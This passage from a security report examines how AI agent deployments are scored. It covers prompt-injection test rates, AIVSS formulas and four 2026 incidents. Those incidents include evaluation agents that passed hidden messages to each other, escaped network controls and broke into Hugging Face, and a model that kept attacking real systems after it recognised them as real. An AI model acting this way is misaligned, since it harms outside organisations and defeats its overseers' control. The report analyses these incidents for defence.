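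| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

Repetition helped the attacker in every case, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. If half of all attacks always worked and half never did, an attack picked at random would succeed 50% of the time, and repeating it 100 times wouldn't improve the odds. This doesn't make the agent much safer, since an attacker who finds a reliable attack can keep using it.

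Attackers may also do better than the formula predicts, because their attempts are not always independent. An attacker may learn from each refusal, and an agent with memory may carry hostile text from one email into the next. But a company that blocks a sender after three suspicious messages ends the series of attempts early.

The tester's sample has the same weakness. If the 50 attacks are all rewordings of one email, they are closer to one test repeated than to 50 different tests, and the 6% bound applies only to that kind of email. The bound never covers kinds of attack the tester didn't try. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound would be 2.3% if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, but no sample can include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

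### Why a few tests do not assess an entry

A framework entry is much broader than any one test. Hostile text could reach the example agent through the body of an email, an attachment or a field of a customer record. The attacker might want to steal a record, obtain a false promise of a refund or have a message sent to a third party. With five styles of attack for each combination, there are 45 different tests to run under Prompt Injection alone, before any repetition, so a tester who runs three of them has not assessed the whole entry.

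Running many tests doesn't solve this if they are all the same type. All 674 attacks on Llama Scout were direct requests for harmful or biased content, and Dheekonda and colleagues show such findings under LLM01:2025, Prompt Injection. None was a hostile email to an agent with tools. The type of attack also affects the results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

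AgentThreatBench has the opposite problem. Its support task is relevant, but at most seven of the eight samples can be attacks. If an agent resisted all seven in a single run, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 35%. Running each sample many times would improve the estimate for those seven attacks but give no information about others.

A scorecard can avoid false reassurance by describing the test in each entry, for instance "LLM01:2026: 50 text emails, fixed set, no leaks; attachments and customer records not assessed". The entry should also include the date and the versions of the model and configuration.

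### Running the tests again after a change

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* reruns known tests whenever a team changes an agent's prompt, model, tools, memory or approval process. A regression is a fault that returns, or a control that stops working, because of an unrelated change. The team writes each known abuse case as a scenario with a rule that must hold, and the software runs these scenarios automatically before a new version goes live. The project is still in OWASP's incubator and puts a stable format and reproducible records of each run ahead of "benchmark-style scoring".

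Once the example company has repaired C3, it could add a scenario with the rule that the lookup tool returns only records belonging to the ticket's customer. Months later, a developer might connect a faster version of the tool using an old staff account that can read the whole database. Every setting the developer checked could look correct, but the scenario would fail before any customer's data was at risk.

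That rule concerns the server, so one direct request is enough to test it. Tests of rules about the model's behaviour need repeating. If a new model obeys a particular hostile email in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while 20 independent runs have about an 88% chance of catching it. A rise from one leak in 50 trials to three in 50 could easily be chance, but the company should investigate any leak.

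The harness can catch only failures that someone has already described. If a team keeps adjusting its filter until the attacks in the stored emails fail, the filter may block little else. The company therefore also needs people to try new attacks from time to time, and it can add each one that works as a scenario. It should run all the scenarios on a schedule as well as after its own changes, because the model or a remote MCP server may change without notice.

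## Turning findings into a score

The example company now has eight check results and perhaps a record of which hostile emails leaked data. Its managers will probably want a single number to compare agents or see whether a month of repairs helped. A tool can combine the same findings in several ways, and the method can determine which fault the company repairs first.

### Four ways to combine results

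Let $P$ be the set of passed checks, $F$ the set of failed checks, and $w_i$ the severity weight of check $i$. The pass rate is the share of these checks that passed:

$$R = \frac{|P|}{|P| + |F|}$$

The example agent passes four of eight checks, so $R$ is 50%. Every check counts equally, so a missing spending cap lowers $R$ as much as access to every customer's record does.

A severity-weighted pass rate gives serious faults more influence:

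$$W = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}{\sum_{i \in P \cup F} w_i}$$

Suppose the security team assigns a weight of 10 to C3 (record access) and C4 (approval of outgoing mail), 7 to C1 (pinned server) and C2 (plaintext credential), and 4 to each of the others. The weights add up to 50, and the passed checks account for 16, so $W$ is 32%.

Another method reports only the worst result, meaning the weight of the most severe failure:

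$$M = \max_{i \in F} w_i$$

$M$ is 0 if nothing failed, and 10 for the example agent. Under this method, passing minor tests can't offset a serious fault, but the result doesn't improve until the company has repaired every fault of the highest severity.

A gate caps the grade while a named dangerous combination exists. If the cap is $c$, then

$$G = \begin{cases} \min(W, c) & \text{if the combination exists} \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

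### Missing results

Both pass rates exclude checks that are not applicable, because counting them as passes would inflate the score. If a tool added ten checks on vector databases, which the example agent doesn't use, and recorded them all as passes, the agent's pass rate would rise from 50% to 78% (14 of 18).

Checks that nobody assessed are harder to handle. Suppose the scanner loses access to the customer database and can no longer assess C3. If the tool leaves C3 out, the pass rate rises to 57% (4 of 7) and the weighted rate to 40% (16 of 40), although the agent hasn't changed. Counting C3 as a failure avoids this, but would penalise a company that had repaired it. A range is more accurate, so the report should give the weighted rate as 32% if C3 fails and 52% if it passes.

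Inapplicable checks don't affect the worst result, but an unassessed check can make it look better than it is. If the company had repaired C4 and the scanner couldn't read C3, the worst confirmed failure would have a weight of 7. The report should then give the worst result as "at least 7, possibly 10".

For a gate, the tool must check each part of the dangerous combination. If it confirms that any part is absent or not applicable, the gate doesn't apply. If some parts are unknown and none is confirmed absent, the tool should apply the cap provisionally and print the reason, so that a failed scan doesn't remove the cap.

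### Two repairs, two orders

Suppose the company has time for one of two repairs this month. Repair A fixes C1 and C2 by pinning the MCP server and removing the plaintext credential. Repair B fixes only C3, by making the server refuse requests for other customers' records. The gate in the table caps the score at 40% as long as a stranger's email can make the agent send out other customers' records without human approval.

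| State of the agent | Pass rate | Weighted pass rate | Worst result | Weighted rate with gate | Can a hostile email reach other customers' records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50% | 32% | 10 | 32% | Yes |
| Repair A | 75% | 60% | 10 | 40% | Yes |
| Repair B | 62.5% | 52% | 10 | 52% | No |
| Both repairs | 87.5% | 80% | 10 | 80% | No |

Repair A scores higher on both pass rates, but only B stops the attack. The worst result doesn't help the company choose between them, because C4 still fails in every row. With the gate, B leads 52% to 40%.

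After repair A, the company still depends on the model to resist the email. Repair B limits the harm the model can do if it is fooled, which is the approach OWASP's project leads recommend in Help Net Security.

Repair A is still worth doing, because a thief with the plaintext credential could bypass the server's new limit. Repair B should come first because anyone can send an email, whereas the thief needs access to the file that contains the credential.

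A has the higher weighted score because the score adds up the repairs. A gains 14 points of weight and B gains 10, so B would score higher only if C3 weighed more than C1 and C2 together. Adding the weights also ignores how C3 and C4 interact. The email attack needs both faults, so the first repair reduces the danger considerably and the second adds another line of defence, but the weighted rate rises by 20 percentage points for each.

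The gate corrects this only if its cap is low enough. With a cap of 55%, repair A would still score higher, at 55% to 52%. The findings don't determine the right cap, so the report should state the reason for the cap next to the score.

### Two rules that can serve as gates

Practitioners already use two rules about dangerous combinations. One is Willison's lethal trifecta. A tool that used it as the gate would apply the cap to any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

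Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, uses a similar set of properties, the third being the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that has all three within one session needs human supervision or some other reliable check on its actions. The example company could satisfy the rule in several ways:

| Property removed | How the agent would work |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It acts only on requests from the company's own staff, and the server removes free text that customers wrote in their records |
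| Sensitive access | It answers strangers from public help pages and can't look up customers |
| Changing state or communicating externally | It drafts replies, and an employee decides whether to send them |

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because "changing state" includes actions such as deleting an order. An agent can therefore break the Rule of Two even if it has no way to send data out.

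### What a gate costs

Neither rule, applied literally, would rank repair B above repair A. After B, the agent still reads strangers' email, opens a private record and sends replies without approval. It still has all three properties, so a gate based on either rule would cap the score at 40% after either repair. Under the Rule of Two, repairing C4 would lift the cap.

The gate in the worked comparison is narrower and applies only if the agent can open records that the email's sender isn't entitled to see. That wording fits the company's problem, but a scanner can't work out who is entitled to which record, so a person has to write the rule, connect it to C3 and review it when the agent's work changes.

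Using the literal rules avoids some of this judgement but causes false alarms. The cap would apply to nearly every agent that answers customer email without supervision, including those whose servers already limit access to one customer. If most of a company's agents have the same cap, the cap no longer shows which to repair first.

The narrow gate can miss real attacks. A genuine customer might forward a message that contains hostile text. If the mail tool accepts any recipient, the agent could send that customer's record to the attacker, and the gate would not apply because the customer on the ticket was entitled to the record. The company could prevent this by restricting replies to the customer's verified address. No gate covers combinations its author hasn't thought of, so the company still needs to review the individual findings.

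Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a recent draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The framework rates ways of making a model assist with cyberattacks on four scales from 0 to 3, then adds up the results. The rating for capability gain, or how much the method offers beyond existing tools, sets both a floor and a ceiling for the others, so an easy method that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high grade. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

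### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores a single fault in an agent rather than the whole deployment. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. OWASP starts from CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws, then raises the score according to what the agent can do. The formula has four inputs:

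| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| $C$: CVSS base score | 0 to 10, using version 4.0 of CVSS |
| $S$: sum of ten agent factors | Each factor is 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full) |
| $T$: threat multiplier | 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, 0.5 if no exploit is known |
| $m$: mitigation factor | 1 for absent or weak mitigation, 0.83 for partial, 0.67 for strong |

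The ten factors are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, variable behaviour, opacity, memory between sessions, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The score is

$$\text{AIVSS} = m\left[C + (10 - C)\times\frac{S}{10}\times T\right]$$

The factors add part of the difference between the base score and 10, so the result can't exceed 10. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low. By default, an assessor uses 0.97 for the threat and 1 for mitigation. An unvalidated safeguard therefore doesn't lower the score by the full amount, and one without any evidence doesn't lower it at all.

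In one of OWASP's worked findings, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant over a long series of conversations, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS base score is only 2.1. OWASP assigns a 1 to natural language, context, variable behaviour, opacity, memory and self-modification, a 0.5 to autonomy, and a 0 to the other three. The factors add up to 6.5, so with the default multipliers the calculation is

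$$2.1 + (10 - 2.1)\times 0.65 \times 0.97 = 7.08$$

This rounds to 7.1, which is High, although CVSS alone rates the flaw Low. OWASP concludes that the risk here comes mainly from the agent's capabilities, and recommends restricting them rather than focusing on the flaw.

### The basis for the AIVSS weights

The numbers in the formula come from reasoning and consensus. The ten factors have equal weight. OWASP justifies the default of 0.97 by arguing that attackers can easily reuse a demonstrated attack written in ordinary language. It calls the value of 0.67 for strong mitigation a "provisional anchor" and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

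OWASP also surveyed the project's contributors in December 2025. They ranked Agent Access Control Violation, the category closest to C3, as the most severe of the ten core risks that AIVSS covers. OWASP presents the survey as external validation, but the contributors aren't independent judges of their own framework. OWASP also didn't use the survey to set the weights of the ten factors.

Equal weights have odd effects when the base score is high. In another worked finding, an attacker makes an agent misuse its tools to infect internal systems, which has a base score of 9.4 and a final score of 9.9. If a person had to approve every action, the autonomy factor would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would still round to 9.9 because the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10 is only 0.6. If the assessor recorded the same approval as a mitigation instead, it would lower the score by up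 to a third.

AIVSS also makes findings harder to tell apart. OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, and CVSS alone would rate three of them Critical. Their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are Critical. OWASP recommends treating scores within one band as equivalent, so those seven are tied. It also warns that the adjustment can substantially change the order of findings, but only one pair of examples with different base scores changes places, by 0.1 and within the same band. The examples may be unrepresentative, since they describe serious scenarios and assume no effective mitigation.

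### Adding ratings that only show an order

Severity ratings are ordinal, so they show which fault is worse but not by how much. The team's weights of 10, 7 and 4 put C3 above C1, and so would 20, 7 and 4. But with the second set, repair A scores 43% (30 of 70) and repair B scores 51% (36 of 70), so B wins instead of A even though the order of severity is the same. Unless the team can explain why C3 is worth 10 and not 20, it has no good basis for scoring A higher than B.

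OWASP acknowledges that AIVSS scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them, but the formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings. An agent with partial autonomy and partial access to tools gets the same total as one with full autonomy and no tools, even though the second agent may be unable to act outside its conversation.

### Counting one fault several times

Related checks can distort the total even if every result is correct. Suppose a vendor splits C2 into three checks, for a credential in a settings file, in a log and in a developer's notes, each with a weight of 7. The example company's credential appears in all three places. Removing and replacing it is one repair, but repair A now scores 69% (44 of 64) and repair B 41% (26 of 64). The gap grows from 8 points to 28 because of how the vendor divided the checks. A tool can reduce this problem by grouping findings with the same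 cause and counting each group once.

AIVSS has a similar problem. In one of OWASP's findings, missing logs determine the base score of 5.3. OWASP then gives the agent a full mark for opacity because of the same missing logs, which raises the final score from 7.8 to 8.3. Both scores are High, so the double counting does little harm here, but it could change the severity rating of a finding closer to a boundary.

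### Precision and letter grades

With eight equally weighted checks, the pass rate has only nine possible values, 12.5 percentage points apart. Writing "62.5%" is arithmetically correct but suggests a finer measurement than the checks provide.

A decimal score can also depend on one debatable rating. In the example of the manipulated assistant, OWASP gives a full mark for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But its scoring guide reserves a full mark for agents that can alter tools or control flow, or generate or execute code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their own prompts or configuration. The lower mark seems to fit better, and would reduce the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the finding from High to Medium. Assessors are likely to disagree about such ratings, as the two who rated the ATLAS-based framework did.

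Letter grades remove the decimals. RiskRubric, a rating project from the Cloud Security Alliance and several security companies, grades AI models from A to F. Its agentic version also uses letter grades but is still a draft, so a company shouldn't treat those grades as a settled standard. Small differences also matter near the boundary between two grades. If a C started at 60%, repair A would earn a C with exactly 60%, but would drop to a D if the team raised the weight of C4 from 10 to 11. A report with letter grades should therefore also show the failed checks and any cap.

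### Ordering repairs with a rough score

The best argument for these scores is that they help a security team with hundreds of findings decide what to fix first. Even crude weights would rank the example agent's open customer database above a missing spending cap. Reading every finding in depth before repairing anything would delay fixing the worst faults.

This defence works well for single repairs. C3 has a weight of 10, while C1 and C2 have 7 each, so a team that repairs the fault with the highest weight first will choose C3 or C4. That order holds for any weights that respect the team's ranking of severity. Repair A scored higher only because it combined two lesser repairs and the score added their weights. The company can therefore use the weights to order its repairs without relying on the total.

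The weights can't break the tie between C3 and C4, so the team has to consider how each repair works. C3 should come first because the server's limit on records applies to every request, whereas approval depends on an employee's attention. OWASP is developing decision trees for agents to use alongside AIVSS, based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. A decision tree is a series of questions about a fault that ends in an action, such as repairing it immediately or at the next scheduled update. For the example company, the first question could be whether a stranger can exploit the fault by sending an email.

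## Recent incidents compared with the checks

Scores and decision trees rank faults before anyone knows which will cause harm. With four incidents from 2026, we can start from the harm and look for a check that could have found the fault beforehand.

Each incident raises three separate questions: does an entry in the OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS or NIST AI 600-1 describe what happened, could someone have tested for the fault in advance, and would fixing the fault probably have prevented the harm or greatly reduced it? A vendor that says its framework "covers" an incident may be able to answer yes only to the first question.

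### The compromised LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets software use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected passwords, keys and access tokens and sent them to a server outside the project's control. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their release process.

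FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* is a developer's account of the malware infecting their computer. The developer's code editor started an MCP server that needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so the software that launched the server downloaded the newest release, which was minutes old. The attack involved no prompt injection. The developer noticed the attack only because a bug in the malware froze the computer.

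This case exposes a gap in C1, which checks whether the company has pinned its MCP server. A company could pass the check and still receive the malware, because the packages that the server depends on could change. The check has to cover everything the server installs. The usual solution is a lock file, which records each package's exact version and a checksum that reveals whether its contents have been altered. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that a list of names and versions without checksums is not a lock file.

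The evidence that pinning works is unusually good because pinned and unpinned installations faced the same attack on the same day. The attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its dependencies. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned. One reason the second figure is lower is that an existing lock file protects a project even if its version rule is loose. A scanner that reads only the version rule would raise a false alarm for such a project.

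The accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and FutureSearch 46, but PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine, so its figure deserves the most weight. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, though the number of victims is probably lower because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

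A daily scan at a random time would have had an 11% chance of running during those 152 minutes. Even then, a scanner that looks for known malicious versions would have found nothing in the first 79 minutes, before anyone had reported the package. One of the two versions stole credentials during installation, so finding it even five minutes later would have been too late. But an unpinned dependency remains until someone fixes it, so even a monthly scan could have reported it in February.

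Frequent scanning matters more for the response. *PYSEC-2026-2*, an advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists both versions, so a scanner can find machines that still have them and the company can replace the stolen credentials. If a machine has already upgraded to a clean version, only its installation logs will show that it was exposed.

PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that refuses packages published within, for example, the last three days. This would have blocked both versions without anyone having to recognise them as malicious. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to pair it with vulnerability scanning that lets those fixes through.

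C2, the check for plaintext credentials, could have reduced the loss but not prevented the infection. The malware also searched environment variables, the values that the operating system passes to a program. A version of C2 that accepts environment variables as safe storage would not have flagged credentials that this malware was built to steal.

The incident fits easily under OWASP's Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) and ASI04, ATLAS's AI Supply Chain Compromise, and NIST's Value Chain and Component Integration. NIST's suggestion to list third parties with access to an organisation's content (GV-6.1-007) would have helped only if the company had included on the list the packages that its suppliers' software installs.

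### Cursor's list of approved commands

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can run commands on the programmer's computer. By default, the agent asks before running each command, but users can choose an automatic mode with an allowlist of commands that it may run without asking. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database from 14 January 2026, describes a flaw in this mode. Before version 2.3, the agent could run certain basic commands without approval even if they were not on the list. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection to change the conditions under which approved commands ran, so that a command the user trusted had a harmful effect.

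This was a disclosed flaw rather than an attack with known victims. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication but the technical impact as "total".

A scanner with the rule "allowlist enabled: pass" would have passed the setting that exposed the user. The allowlist is stricter than letting the agent run everything, but it removes an approval step that Cursor requires by default. The researcher danusminimus, who found the flaw, reports in *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)* that it worked even when the list was empty. In some versions of the attack, the user had to approve a command, but the command looked safe. The same problem could affect C4, since an employee can only judge what the approval screen shows.

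Cursor describes its automatic modes in *Agent Security* as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary", and its earlier documentation said that the company did not consider the allowlist a security control. Either page would have given a scanner's developer good reason not to award a pass for the allowlist.

A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* confirms that Cursor doesn't apply the command allowlist in sandbox mode, which restricts file and network access instead. The settings screen still displays the list, so a scanner that finds it filled in could report a control that has no effect.

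Other checks would have worked better. From 14 January, any scanner that compares installed software with the vulnerability database could have flagged versions of Cursor before 2.3. C8, which forbids a shell tool, would have failed this kind of agent earlier, but a company that uses an agent to write and test code would probably have recorded an exception. A more practical rule would fail any agent that reads outside content and can run commands without approval. Applying that rule doesn't require knowing about the flaw. Returning to Cursor's default would have closed the route that NVD describes, although users would then have to approve every command.

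Security teams also had a public warning about the allowlist. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes an earlier way to bypass it, which Cursor had fixed by August 2025. A team that learned of this bypass could have stopped relying on the allowlist five months before the new flaw became public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions. The agents obtained credentials and limited internal data,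 and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI's report makes it possible to compare the events with what a check could have shown at each stage.

| Date | Event | What a check could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate runs leave messages for one another in an internal software service, using a credential that OpenAI gave them all | Supposedly separate agents can write to the same place |
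| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects unusual network activity, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | Monitoring works, but the alert doesn't lead to a shutdown |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of the service | Monitoring works again, and staff take the service offline |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI removes the shared credential from new research workloads and blocks the known weak points | A new scan would record the repair |
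| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | Known faults repaired |
| 8–9 July | Agents find another way to exchange messages and use an unknown flaw to reach the internet | A settings scan can't look for a flaw that nobody knows about |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity only on 19 July |

ATLAS describes Hugging Face's side of the break-in well. It fits OpenAI's side badly, as it does any case in which an operator loses control of its own agent. Escape to Host (AML.T0105) describes part of what the agents did, but MITRE wrote it for an attacker. OWASP's Rogue Agents (ASI10) fits better. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) does not fit, because it covers attackers who forge, alter or intercept messages, and here the agents wrote the messages themselves.

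Checking each agent separately would also have missed the message board. Each agent needed the software service to install packages, used a credential that OpenAI had issued, and could write messages without exploiting a software flaw. Each could therefore have passed a check of its own permissions, even though together they had a channel that OpenAI had not planned. A scanner could find this kind of problem with existing technology by listing every place that each agent can write to and comparing the lists for overlaps.

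Tests that give a single agent a fresh environment have the same gap. The shared messages also let an agent start with information that another had left behind, so OpenAI's evaluation runs weren't independent.

Finding the shared credential would probably not have prevented the break-in, which happened even though OpenAI had removed the credential from new research workloads before evaluations resumed. A clear rule for stopping evaluations might have helped more. NIST suggests setting criteria for switching a system off (MG-2.4-004). A rule that no evaluation may continue while agents are exchanging unauthorised messages would have applied by late May, when an internal team saw agents doing this. But the rule would have helped only if that team had told the people able to enforce it, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of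 the messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outside evidence on this point is limited. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decisions in May and June, when a stopping rule would have mattered most.

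### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs involved three models and affected three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data.

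Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Models that had been told to break into a fictional company therefore attacked real ones. When there were signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped.

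A sentence in a prompt is the weakest kind of declared setting because it has no effect on the network. If a scanner had accepted the prompt or Irregular's description of the environment as evidence, it would have marked isolation as a pass. A scanner with access to the network settings would probably have found the open connection. Without that access, the correct result would have been "not assessed", which should have led someone to ask Irregular for evidence.

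Before the evaluation, a tester can easily check the effective setting by trying to open a harmless outside page from every machine the agent can use, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. Testing only the machine on which the agent starts may not be enough, since the agent might reach another machine that has its own connection. Anthropic says that careful validation of all internet access paths could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Testing every machine this way would very probably have prevented these six runs, because the models used a connection that was already open. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI's network controls refused a direct attempt to reach the internet and the agent then found a way around them.

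Reading a sample of transcripts would have been much less reliable. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Automated monitoring of every run would have had a better chance, and Anthropic's review found all three incidents within two days of starting. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

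In one of the incidents, the model published a malicious package on PyPI. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which exposed credentials that the model then used to gain further access. A three-day cooldown would have protected ordinary users but not the scanner, whose job was to install and examine new packages. LiteLLM's maintainers also trace their compromise to a security scanner, which is another reason to pin scanners as well as MCP servers.

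The labels are less helpful. Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) fits because the models had network access they should not have had. Rogue Agents (ASI10) fits less well because the models were mostly pursuing their assigned task. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but also says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what Anthropic wants. No OWASP entry specifically covers an operator giving an agent false information about its surroundings. NIST's suggestion to verify security measures regularly (MS-2.7-009) fits only as loosely as it fits C3.

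### What labels fitted after the event can prove

Someone who already knows what went wrong can nearly always find a suitable label, because the frameworks together have hundreds of entries, many of them broad. NVD's entry for the single flaw in Cursor lists six types of weakness. A good match shows that the frameworks are useful for describing incidents, but it is weak evidence that anyone using them would have anticipated those incidents.

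Some labels are also newer than the incidents they describe. The closest ATLAS technique for the flaw in Cursor is Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107), which MITRE created on 30 January 2026, 16 days after NVD published the flaw. The match is loose, because MITRE defines the Defense Evasion tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, and an allowlist isn't that kind of software.

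The same bias affects the proposed checks. Comparing the places where agents can write is an easy check to suggest after reading that OpenAI's agents left one another messages. Before the incident, it might have produced hundreds of harmless overlaps, and a busy team could have ignored the one that mattered. The case for pinning is stronger because some developers had pinned LiteLLM before the attack, and their installations were safe.

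A fair test of whether the checks predict incidents would use a list chosen in advance. A reviewer who doesn't know which companies later had an incident would apply the list to the configurations of companies that did and companies that didn't. If both groups failed a check equally often, that check would be a poor predictor, though the fault might still be worth repairing.

Four chosen cases also can't show how often checks prevent harm. They are included because each tests a different kind of check and all became public. Two come from AI developers that were testing attack skills without the usual safeguards, in conditions very different from those of an agent answering customer email. None is the theft of a customer's record through a hostile email, so they don't show how common that attack is. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 aren't a general incident rate either, because they depended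 on a particular error in certain test environments.

The table gives the verdicts for each case, using the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM list.

| Incident | Does a label exist? | Does a check exist? | Would a settings scan have found the problem? | Would the check have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM package | Yes: LLM04:2026, ASI04; AI Supply Chain Compromise; Value Chain and Component Integration | Yes: every dependency pinned, with checksums | Yes, if it reads the dependencies as well as the MCP server's version | Very probably, for any company that had repaired the fault before 24 March |
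| Cursor allowlist | Yes: LLM01:2026, LLM10:2026, ASI05; AML.T0051, AML.T0107; MS-2.7-009 | Yes: no unapproved commands for an agent that reads outside content, and a version check after disclosure | The risky mode, yes; the flaw itself, only after disclosure. A rule that rewards the allowlist would have passed it | Probably, but there was no known attack to prevent |
| Hugging Face break-in | In part: LLM03:2026, ASI10; MG-2.4-004. ATLAS fits the victim's side | In part: shared write access and rules for stopping a run | The shared access, if it compares agents; the unknown flaw, no | Uncertain: the break-in followed the removal of the shared credential, but a stopping rule might have prevented it |
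| Anthropic's evaluations | In part: LLM03:2026; MS-2.7-009. ATLAS fits the victims' side | Yes: a connection test from every machine the agent can use | Only with access to the real network settings | Very probably |

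## Does a high score mean a secure deployment?

Suppose the example company repairs its four failed checks, so that the agent passes all eight, and then sends it 50 hostile emails without a leak. The scorecard shows 100%, and a manager concludes that the agent is secure. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The framework entries cover the serious harms.
2. The checks detect the failures under each entry.
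3. The configuration that the team assessed is the one that keeps running.
4. The controls hold against an attacker who adapts to them.
5. The combined score ranks deployments by risk.

The manager needs the first four premises to call this agent secure, and the fifth to call it safer than an agent that scored 80%. An argument can be weak even when each of its premises is plausible. If each of the first four had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). That figure limits how far the score alone can support the claim that the agent is secure. The probability that the agent is secure may be higher, because it can be secure even if a premise is false.

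### Harms that no check looks for

Some harms fit no entry well. One example is Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, in which an operator gave its agents false information about their surroundings.

Other harms don't show up in any single deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, recommends tracking how many institutions depend on the same model, agent platform or data source. The recommendation appears in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. If thousands of companies run their support agents on one model, a faulty update could make all of them send wrong replies on the same morning, even if every company had a perfect scorecard the day before. OWASP's entry on Cascading Failures (ASI08) covers a similar risk, but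 it concerns faults that spread through connected agents, whereas these support agents could fail together without being connected.

The frameworks' entries are broad, and a company can add its own checks. For example, the example company checks C3 even though it has no close match in NIST AI 600-1. But added checks only help with harms that somebody at the company has thought of.

The second premise has a different problem, which is that most checks test whether an agent is permitted to do something. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* argues that the most damaging cases often involve an agent doing something it was allowed to do, with unintended consequences. For example, the repaired agent could look up the right customer but include in its reply an internal note that the company suspects her of fraud. C3 would pass because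 the record is hers, and C4 would pass even if the employee approved the reply without noticing the note.

A check can still be useful if it misses some failures. Once someone has thought of the fraud note, the company can have the server remove internal notes from every record it returns, and test that it does.

### Changes and adaptive attackers

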